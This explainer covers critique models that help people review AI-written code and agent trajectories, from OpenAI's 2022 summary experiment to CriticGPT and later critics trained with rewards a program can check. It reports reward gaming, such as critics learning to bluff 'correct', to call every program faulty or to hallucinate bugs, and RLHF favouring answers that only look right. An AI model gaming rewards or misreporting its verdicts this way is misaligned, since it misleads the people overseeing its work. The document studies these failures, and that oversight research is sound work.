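# Critique models that help people review AI-written code and agent trajectories

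## What is critique-assisted review, and where did it begin?

In critique-assisted review, a language model (the *critic*) reads work that an AI system has produced and writes comments on suspected flaws (the *critique*), usually quoting the part of the work that each comment addresses. A person sees the critique before or while deciding whether the work is good enough, and this is called an *assisted review*. Researchers at OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2022, on summaries of stories and articles. Interest has since moved to computer code and, more recently, to the records that AI agents leave when they carry out long tasks.

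Suppose a web shop sometimes charges people twice when they press the payment button twice. A programmer gives the problem to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, and half an hour later the agent reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. A colleague who has never seen this part of the code has ten minutes to decide whether to approve the fix, which is sixty lines long and spread across four files. The new code treats two payments as duplicates if they are for the same amount and arrive within a minute of each other, so the shop will drop a customer's payment if someone else has just bought the same thing. No test covers that case. The colleague might find the problem by reading closely, or because a critique model has quoted the line that compares the amounts and commented that it ignores who is paying. She would still have to check whether the comment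 is true, but she would have one line to check instead of sixty. To find out what else the agent did, she would have to read its *trajectory*, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results, which can be far longer than the fix.

Reviewers now face this situation more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI tools to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, submitted for review before it is merged.) The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.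 The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests with at least one human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, though this is mostly not assisted review in the sense used here, because much of it replaced a human reader. The firm is also an unusually favourable case, with no cap on tool spending and many new repositories, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. They found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but shows little more, because developers don't revert defects they haven't noticed.

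Two numbers describe how good a reviewer is, whether the reviewer is a person, a critic or both together. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of the reported flaws that are real. If the sixty lines contain four real flaws and a critic reports five, of which two are real, its recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its precision is 2/5, or 40%. The other three reports are *hallucinated bugs*. A *nitpick* is a true report that is too unimportant to be worth the reader's time, so it doesn't lower precision. Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a critic that objects to every line will miss few flaws, but most of its objections will be wrong. Measuring recall also requires knowing what the real flaws are, and much of the difficulty in this field arises because people usually don't know.

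### Why AI researchers wanted critics

The original motive for critique-assisted review came from the way companies train chat assistants, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure depends on human judgement. If raters consistently miss some kind of flaw, an answer that only looks right earns the same score as one that is right, and training may well push the model to produce more answers that only look right. The problem should get worse as models take on work that people cannot judge well unaided. Methods that use AI to help people judge such work are called *scalable oversight*.

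Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed one such method, *recursive reward modelling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this can fail, for instance on yes-or-no questions, but they think it holds again if the person asks for an explanation along with the answer. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge themselves, then use it to help them judge a harder task, train the next model on those assisted judgements, and repeat. Critique is a natural first step because pointing out flaws helps people judge almost any kind of work, and because checking a stated flaw is usually easier than finding it.

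Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, who ran the experiment on summaries, make the case for critiques with an analogy from complexity theory. Someone who judges an answer directly has to recognise that it is good. Someone with a critic can use a different test:

answer *a* is acceptable if, for every critique *c* of *a*, the person checks *c* and finds that it does not hold.

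The person judges one objection at a time and never has to judge the whole answer. Most theorists believe that problems of the form "is there an answer to which no valid objection exists?" make up a larger class than problems whose answers one can check directly. Adding a round of critiques of critiques would extend the class further. The test is idealised, since it works only if the critic produces a valid objection whenever one exists and the person judges each objection correctly. How far real critics and people fall short of this is an empirical question.

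### Critiques for people and critiques for models

A model can also use a critique of its own work to revise that work. This is called self-correction, and it is easy to confuse with assisted review because the critique may be identical in both. Saunders and colleagues tried both uses with the same model. Their large models wrote better summaries when they revised using a critique, provided the model first picked the most promising of several critiques. Small models gained little or nothing. However, having the model write several revisions without any critique and keep the best one appeared to work at least as well, so it isn't clear that writing a critique helped much for a given amount of computation.

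A human reviewer needs different things from a critique than a model correcting its own work does. She has to understand the comment, find the place it refers to and decide whether it is true, all in less time than it would take to read everything herself. "The answer is too vague" might help a model write a better draft, but it gives a reviewer hardly anything to verify. If a false complaint leads a model to write a worse draft, one can compare it with the old draft and discard it, but a person who believes a false complaint may reject good work and never learn of the mistake. Evidence that a model repairs its own errors is therefore at best weak evidence that its critiques would improve people's judgement. Testing that requires comparing people who see the critiques with people who don't.

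### The 2022 experiment on summaries

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story or the duties of a ministry. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. The critic was a GPT-3-style language model that the team fine-tuned to imitate human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning. It also learned to write summaries, so it was sometimes critiquing its own summaries.

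The experiment's participants, whom the paper calls labelers, were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. They came from the same pool that had written the training critiques, so the critic's comments were, in a sense, the kind they would write themselves when working carefully.

Each labeler saw a question, a summary, and a source text of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words). They were asked to write as many different critiques as possible, to read only as much of the text as that required, and to take enough time to cover everything in nine cases out of ten. They had no time limit. They also rated each summary from 1 to 7 and the severity of each flaw from minor to critical. Half of the labelers worked without help. The other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, sorted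 by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could see these estimates, and could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. Each person wrote some honestly and others to mislead, planting a serious flaw that a reader would struggle to notice. Labelers reviewed all three kinds of summary with and without help, which made six conditions. For each question, a different labeler took each condition, and none of them had seen the text before.

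Assisted labelers reported more flaws than unassisted labelers on all three kinds of summary, about 50% more overall. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports the same 50% increase for model-written summaries alone. For model-written summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and gave an average mark of 5.6, while assisted labelers found something in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of what the assisted labelers submitted came from the critic, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

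That last figure can mean that the comments were good enough to stand as written, or that people clicked without checking them. A higher count of reported flaws doesn't settle which, because the count would also rise if the critic persuaded labelers to report false flaws. The misleading summaries therefore matter much more than the ordinary ones, because the person who planted the flaw had written down what it was, and later checked whether the other labelers had found it and whether their remaining critiques were valid.

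| On misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The margins are one standard error. In their introduction, Saunders and colleagues describe the first row as finding the flaw 50% more often, but going from 27 to 45 is an increase of two thirds. The difference is about two and a half standard errors if one treats the two groups as independent, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The difference in the third row is within the noise. The fourth row is reassuring because people with a critic reported more, and what they reported was true about as often, so in this setting recall rose with hardly any loss of precision. The assisted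 group still missed the planted flaw more often than not.

One of the team's published sample cases shows how a critique can help a labeler find an error. An honest summary described Azerbaijan's interior ministry as preventing offences "by the police service and ministry staff". The misleading version replaced the police with judges. The unassisted labeler complained of two omissions but missed the false claim. The assisted labeler adopted the critic's comment that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by the judges and ministry staff. Judging by the honest summary, this comment is half wrong, since the ministry is responsible for preventing offences by its own staff, but it pointed to the right sentence.

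For the ordinary summaries, assisted labelers reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones, and omissions increased more than factual errors. In another sample, an honest summary of a story about a dead co-worker said that the narrator had looked for him "at the court". The unassisted labeler gave it full marks, while the assisted one pointed out, with the critic's help, that the two men worked at a golf course. The correction was accurate, but the error was unlikely to mislead anyone. On the model's summary of the same story, the unassisted labeler caught a small factual slip, while the assisted labeler submitted only the critic's complaint about extraneous information. This is a single case with different labelers, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how a critic's list might draw attention to less important flaws. Saunders and colleagues list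 nitpicking among the limits of the work, and also note that the model could recognise some flawed summaries without being able to state the flaw.

Assistance helped people find more flaws but hardly changed the time they took. Labelers with a critic were slightly slower, but the difference disappeared after the team adjusted for the number of critiques each labeler wrote. Each extra critique took about a minute. An earlier trial varied how many comments people saw. Without help, they took 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary. With four comments they took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they took 6.3 minutes and found 1.31.

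An experiment in the appendix tested more directly whether critiques improve judgement. The team had first tried to help people choose the better of two answers, taking the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by humans improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but critiques written by the model gave small improvements that were within the noise. The team dropped this design, reasonably, because it needed too much labelling to show an effect. The famous result is therefore about finding flaws, and it leaves open whether people then reach better verdicts. Assisted labellers gave lower marks, so their verdicts did change, but for ordinary summaries there is no evidence that the new verdicts were more accurate.

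How impressive this result is depends partly on how hard the unassisted labelers were trying. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, called the 50% figure "a surprisingly strong result" in his December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He offered one possible explanation, that the labelers may not have been very careful. If so, the critic was mostly making up for lapses of attention, and more diligent labelers would have gained less from it. That may not matter much for everyday review, since a reviewer whose workload has doubled is not at her most diligent either. It matters a great deal for scalable oversight, which aims to use critics to help people see flaws they could not have found by trying harder.

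Later work on written texts has moved to harder material, mainly scientific papers, but has not repeated the controlled comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers did not, 81.8% were correct. That is respectable precision for the points most useful to a human reader. Whether readers use such points is less certain. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members after a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence. Of those who answered, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. These figures are self-reported, and people may be poor judges of what changed their minds. For code, researchers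 did return to controlled tests, beginning with CriticGPT, a critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained for the purpose in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

### What made summaries an easy case

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of testing critics on summaries, which people understand well and can evaluate in only about ten minutes. An easy task leaves little room for improvement, so in general it should make a critic look less useful than it would be on difficult work. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a positive result on an easy task might not repeat on a hard one. The second worry seems more serious for code and agents, because summaries are easy in ways that help the person check the critic.

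The team aimed for answers of two to ten sentences, so a labeler could keep the whole answer in mind while reading the comments. The labeler also has the source text, which almost always shows whether a critique is right. If a critique says that the soldiers took the father and not the mother, the labeler can look up the passage. A programmer who reads that a comparison in the code ignores who is paying has no such passage to consult, so she has to work out what the code would do, or run it.

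A critique can also quote the specific words that contain a flaw. The team tested this by having the model add supporting quotations to its critiques, with buttons that took the labeler to the quoted passage. This saved a little under a minute per summary but had no effect on the number of flaws people found. Highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text, which takes no understanding, saved almost as much time.

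## How is a model trained to criticise code?

Training a critic with RLHF requires people to judge which of several critiques is best. They can't do this reliably if they don't know what is wrong with the code, because people often can't tell whether a comment on unfamiliar code is true. When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT at OpenAI in 2024, they addressed this by making sure that, for most of the training data, the rater already knew of at least one real bug. The rest of the procedure is close to the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and both models started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint.

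### Inserting the bugs

The team began with coding questions from ChatGPT's training data and the answers ChatGPT had given. They kept answers that were at least half Python and extracted the largest block of code from each. A contractor edited this code to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review.

To check that each bug was hard enough to find, the contractor also sampled three critiques from an existing critic, and at least one had to miss the bug. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. The researchers updated the existing critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. The rule allows bugs that the critic finds two times out of three, which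 is probably for the best, because training has little to reinforce if a critic never finds the bug.

All this is expensive, but collecting ratings on unaltered answers instead would have taught the critic less, because many of those answers contain no serious flaw. Raters are also swayed by style, and they struggle to verify obscure claims or notice what a critique has left out. When a bug is known, raters can answer a fairly objective question, whether the critique found it, and they agreed with each other on that more often than on any other question about a critique. They often disagreed about which critique was better when the answers were poorly rated ones taken straight from ChatGPT's data, with no known bug to refer to. Agreement improved significantly on code with an inserted bug and its description.

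The team also trained critics without any of the altered code. Unsurprisingly, these did much worse on inserted bugs, but they also did much worse on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model. I think this would be decent evidence for inserting bugs if people, rather than GPT-4, had done the grading and the team had tried more than one compute budget. With far more ratings, some of the noise might average out.

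Training on inserted bugs also has a drawback, because the critic learns to look for the kinds of bug that people insert. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that the work focused on errors that can be pointed out in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer.

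### From ratings to a critic

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Language models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
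- Does it contain at least one fake problem (a hallucinated bug)?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, relative to the others?

Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent raters did, though they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful.

The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ranking of critiques. The instructions told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. No formula set how to weigh nitpicks against real bugs, so the critic learned the balance implied by the contractors' overall judgements. The team trained the critic against this reward model with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that makes highly scored outputs more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model.

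To measure the effect of this training, the team compared trained critics of several sizes with ChatGPT models of the same sizes that were only prompted for a critique. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs in both groups. Extrapolating from this trend, McAleese and colleagues estimate that a prompted model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT without the search described below, though they call the extrapolation naive. The estimate also covers only inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT mostly trained on, so the advantage on naturally occurring bugs may well be smaller.

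The same kind of rating served to compare finished critics. If a rater gives critique A a higher mark than critique B, A wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The team summarised the results as *Elo scores*, a system best known from chess, in which each critic has a score *R* and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Solving for the difference gives R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, which gives 400 × log₁₀(0.628/0.372) ≈ 91 points. The paper's 69% confidence interval for that rate, 60.5% to 65.1%, corresponds to roughly 74 to 108 points. These points measure raters' overall preference, so a critic can gain some by being more concise without finding more bugs.

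### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT rather cautious, with fewer false claims but also fewer real problems reported. To get longer critiques without retraining, the team used a procedure they named *Force Sampling Beam Search*. It exploits the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage of code:

1. Start a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample *n* = 4 continuations.
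2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best *k* = 2.
3. Remove the end-of-text signal from each of the two, and also the last paragraph if it quotes nothing. Add the opening marker again to force another comment, and sample 4 continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been *d* = 4 rounds.
5. From all the critiques produced in all rounds, choose the one with the highest value of reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

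The first round gives 4 candidates and each later round gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. Suppose that two of the 28 look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Reward score | Quoted passages | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Long critique | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The short critique scores higher if the bonus is below 0.2 per quoted passage, and the long one if it is above. At 0.2 they tie, because the long critique's three extra passages make up for a reward score that is 0.6 lower. The team tried four settings of the bonus, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages, and used the setting that gave four for most of their results. Whoever runs the critic can make it more thorough or more cautious by changing this one number, but the reward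 model still has to distinguish good additional comments from bad ones.

### Rewards that a program can check

CriticGPT needed contractors to create the bugs and to judge the critiques. Since 2025 several groups have replaced the human judgements with a reward that a program can compute. In the simplest version, the critic ends with a verdict on whether the code is correct. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise.

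Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, applied the same idea to the trajectories of coding agents. They had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and explain what made the difference, then trained a smaller model to imitate about 10,000 of these explanations. Next they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the model correctly predicted whether the agent's work passed the tests and −1 if it didn't. Accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. A critic that approved everything would have matched the 66% after imitation, because 66% of the test trajectories were successes. The final model recognised 64% of the failures, while the original recognised almost none.

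When training rewards only the verdict, a critic that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still gets the full reward. Hu and Chong have not yet tested whether their model's explanations are coherent and grounded in evidence. This is a serious gap for human reviewers, who need the explanation to know what to look at.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward the whole critique based on the revision it leads to. Their critic reads a programming problem and a solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, which stays fixed, uses the critique to rewrite the solution, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes all the tests. PPO proved unstable. It relies on a separate network to predict each critique's reward, and those predictions were noisy because the reward also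 depends on how the second model rewrites the code. The team switched to *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several critiques of the same code and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the rewriting model solved 7.9% of problems without a critique, 8.4% with critiques from an untrained copy of itself, and 11.8% with critiques from the trained critic. A good deal of the trained critic's improvement came from leaving correct solutions alone. After its initial training by imitation, revisions turned 3.0% of all solutions from right to wrong. Reinforcement learning cut this to 0.9%.

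However, a critique can earn this reward without identifying the bug, for instance by describing a different algorithm that works. The results show some sign of this. Revised programs resembled the originals less when they followed the trained critic's advice (average similarity 0.31) than when they followed self-critique (0.48), which Xie and colleagues attribute to the trained critic recommending major restructuring more often. Such advice may be excellent for a model that can rewrite a program in seconds, but a person deciding whether to approve the existing program would learn less from it.

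A stricter approach is to reward evidence that the code fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a critic named Arbiter on competition programs. Arbiter can run code while it works, and it finishes by submitting a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it suspects a bug at run time, a small program that generates an input on which the code should fail. A separate judge, which has a reference solution, then checks that input. For a program that is really faulty, the reward builds up like this:

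| What Arbiter achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| Its input generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Approving a correct program earns the full 1.00, since no input could prove that a program is correct. The small early rewards give the critic something to learn from before it can break programs. A trial run that rewarded only the verdict showed why the large reward is needed. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the critic could score well by calling nearly every program faulty. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its tool use fell from about five times per program to less than once.

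With the full reward, Arbiter could break 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%, and its verdicts on a new benchmark were 87.4% accurate, up from 71.4%. Deng and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for approving faulty programs but did not keep it. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of approvals that were right from 77.8% to 81.0%, but it lowered the share of correct programs that the critic approved from 76.7% to 62.9%.

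A failing input is also useful to a person, who can run it to confirm that the program fails. But training does not reward the model for making the written diagnosis accurate, so the diagnosis could still misdescribe why the program fails.

Competition problems have precise rules about legal inputs, which most software lacks. *ExecCritic* (2026) applies the approach to bug reports in code repositories by training a model to write a test. The model gets no reward unless the test fails on the unrepaired code and passes on a known correct repair. If it does both, the reward increases with how well the test separates correct from incorrect repairs written by models.

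### When the reward teaches false reports

Tests can reveal faults in a program but cannot prove it correct. A critic whose reward is based on tests will therefore also be rewarded for approving any faulty program that passes them. Such programs may be common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the model-written patches that passed the tests in its audited tasks were wrong.

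In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. The answer "correct" always earns *b*, without being checked, and the answer "buggy" earns *r* if it comes with an input on which the code really fails. If the model finds such an input in a share *p* of its attempts, then on a faulty program an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" earns *b*. Honesty should survive if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. One of their code models started with *p* = 0.735, so with *r* = 1 the two options earn the same when *b* = 0.735. Across two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Most runs that started below it did, except for some just under the threshold in which the model improved at honest attempts quickly enough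 for them to earn more than bluffing.

The full condition is slightly stricter, because training on correct programs also makes the model more likely to answer "correct". This effect fades once the model has learned to handle those programs, so in runs just above the threshold, the model moves towards bluffing at first and then recovers.

A very large reward for demonstrated bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that learns to call faulty programs buggy also becomes more likely to call correct ones buggy. At *pr*/*b* = 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models were small (around 3 to 4 billion parameters) and the programs were short functions with a single altered spot, so I wouldn't expect the exact numbers to carry over to larger critics, but I see no reason why the direction of the effect would differ.

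Something similar happens when models are trained to fix bugs. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a debugging model only for passing tests raised its pass rate but also taught it to edit more and to hallucinate bugs in correct code. To correct this, the paper adds a reward for small edits that a check has confirmed to be right.

### Known bugs without contractors

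McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, in the hope that these would be closer to the mistakes models really make. Researchers have since done this for models that repair code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) instructs a model to remove parts of a working repository, along with the tests that would expose the damage, and to leave no hints. Bugs made this way may not be realistic. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) has one model both create and fix bugs, and reports that the bugs can become unrealistic if tests are the only source of reward. It addresses this by anchoring the process to reference collections of bugs.

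Another source is the history of real projects. When developers fix a bug, one can often trace it back to the change that introduced it, and then ask a critic to review that earlier change. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, trained a commercial bug detector on bugs of this kind. A language model compares the critic's reports with the known bugs, which gives a precision *P* and a recall *R* for each change. The aim was to raise a standard combination of the two,

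F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

in which a smaller β puts more weight on precision. Early versions used β = 1, and colleagues who tried them found that they flagged many harmless changes, so the team switched to β = 0.5.

The final reward was ½*P* + *R*, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. It is a linear approximation to F near the model's starting point, where the weight on precision relative to recall is (*R*/β*P*)². The reward gives recall more weight, even though F favours precision when β = 0.5, as it was here. The weight of ½ implies that recall started at about 35% of precision, so there was more to gain from finding additional bugs. With β = 1 at the same starting point, the weight on precision would have been only one eighth.

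On held-out bugs from the same source, training closed the critic's 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on the β = 1 version of the score. On bugs from the company's own code, the gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29. These figures come from the developers and suggest that only part of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar code. The reward also counts a report as false if it describes a real bug that nobody has fixed yet, which may lead the critic to report slightly too few bugs.

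Past reviews can supply known flaws as well. *Sphinx* (2026) turns a reference review of a pull request into a checklist and rewards the critic for the items its own review covers. Long reviews tend to cover more items whether or not they are better, so the reward includes a penalty for length.

### Training for the person who reads the comment

None of these automatic rewards measures whether a person could use the critique. OpenAI's later work comes closer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. They say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, and it was trained to favour precision over recall. They treat its task as separate from the automatic checks used to train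 code-writing models. Those checks can be oversensitive and may use extra information about the task's requirements. A deployed reviewer, however, has to infer what the developer intended, and developers will stop trusting it if it raises too many false alarms.

Once a reviewer is in daily use, developers' reactions and the changes they make can also be used to train it, as Trębacz points out in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to say which were right, because the code wasn't theirs. Her experience suggests that developers can also misjudge comments on their own code. Several times she thought a comment on her code was wrong, and found that it was correct only after an hour of close study. If she had rejected such a comment in the first minute and OpenAI had trained on her reaction,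 the model would have learned to stop making a correct comment.

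## Do people catch more bugs when a model has criticised the code first?

People who start from a critic's comments report more problems than people who start without them. Whether they also catch more of the serious bugs seems to depend on whether the critic is better than the reviewers at finding those bugs. Two experiments on code produced results that seem to conflict at first. OpenAI's contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help than without it, but professional developers who started from a GPT-4 review found the same share of deliberately inserted flaws as developers who had no help.

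### CriticGPT's reviewers

McAleese and colleagues drew their reviewers from the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. The median contractor reported five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. The answers in the critic's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines, and few working reviewers get 50 minutes for so little code.

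In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. An assisted critique was therefore largely CriticGPT's text with parts removed, so some of its quality was due to CriticGPT.

Other contractors rated the finished critiques. They saw four critiques of the same code together, along with a description of a bug in the code, and didn't know who or what had written each critique. The assisted reviews were of real ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. The bugs were the model's own mistakes, but a person had already caught each one, so the test leaves out the bugs people can't find unaided, where scalable oversight is most needed.

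| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error to each side. The usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide. For the assisted reviewers it would run from roughly 56% to 65%, which still excludes 50%. The gap between the first two rows could be noise. On inserted bugs, which people find harder and which CriticGPT had mostly trained on, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

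Raters also judged whether each critique had missed any clear and severe problem. Assisted people did substantially better on this than unassisted people, but no better than CriticGPT alone. They did improve on CriticGPT's critiques by deleting some of its hallucinated bugs and nitpicks.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why they did worse. They thought the most important reason was that people made fewer comments when they had no help. The second was missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some inserted bugs. If short reviews were the main problem, anything that gets people to write more might provide part of the benefit. Jan Leike suspected something similar about the labelers in the summary experiment. The team also thinks some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors represent the people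 who were rating ChatGPT's code at the time, so the result shouldn't be extended to the best reviewers.

### What the 60% figure measures

The 60.4% in the table is the rate at which raters preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it, so a critic that made no difference would score 50%. It does not mean that accuracy rose by 60% or that people caught 60% more bugs. For example, if CriticGPT's help led to a better critique in one case out of five and made no difference otherwise, 100 comparisons would give 20 wins and 80 ties. With ties counted as half a win, the preference rate would be 20 + 40 = 60%. As with the Elo scores, some wins could come from more concise wording rather than from bugs found.

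The figure also describes critiques, whereas a review is usually meant to produce a verdict on the code. McAleese and colleagues assume that raters who catch more problems will grade the code more accurately. But when they tested verdicts directly, using pairs of contest programs in which only one was correct, the critics gave no significant help.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT, without its search procedure, wrote critiques of a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of the answers were for tasks other than code. If a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate trial without critiques, a second contractor rated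 "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the figures don't show that critiques make people four times as likely to notice a serious flaw. Suppose the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 such answers. People reviewing those 250 with critiques would find 60 seriously flawed answers, the same number they would find by reviewing all 1,000 without critiques. The critic would have usefully saved them 750 reviews, but they would not have found more flawed answers. If the critic had flagged 800 answers, people reviewing those with critiques would have found 192 seriously flawed ones. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often the critic flagged an answer, so the comparison can't show how many additional flaws people found.

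The two groups also faced different questions, because contractors with a critique were judging a specific claimed bug. Nobody independently checked whether the bugs they accepted were real, so some of the 24% may be hallucinations that sounded convincing. Giving a second group the same flagged answers without the critiques could separate the effect of choosing suspicious answers from the effect of reading a critique.

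The result supports using critics to choose which answers to review again, as long as most of the accepted criticisms were correct. When the team prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward model scores, reviewers caught problems more often and the critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs.

### An experiment that counted known flaws

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals. The experiment used six small programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, each in a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers inserted 48 flaws, avoiding very obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. Most would make the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code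 or documentation that no longer matched the code. Bugs that affect what the program does made up 22% of the flaws in Java and 36% in Python.

Each developer reviewed three programs: one without help, one starting from a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence prompt, and one starting from a review that listed exactly the inserted flaws. The researchers wrote the last review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated, to simulate a critic that finds every flaw. The comments appeared in the code editor, attached to the lines they concerned, and developers could delete them, change them or add more. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

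| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
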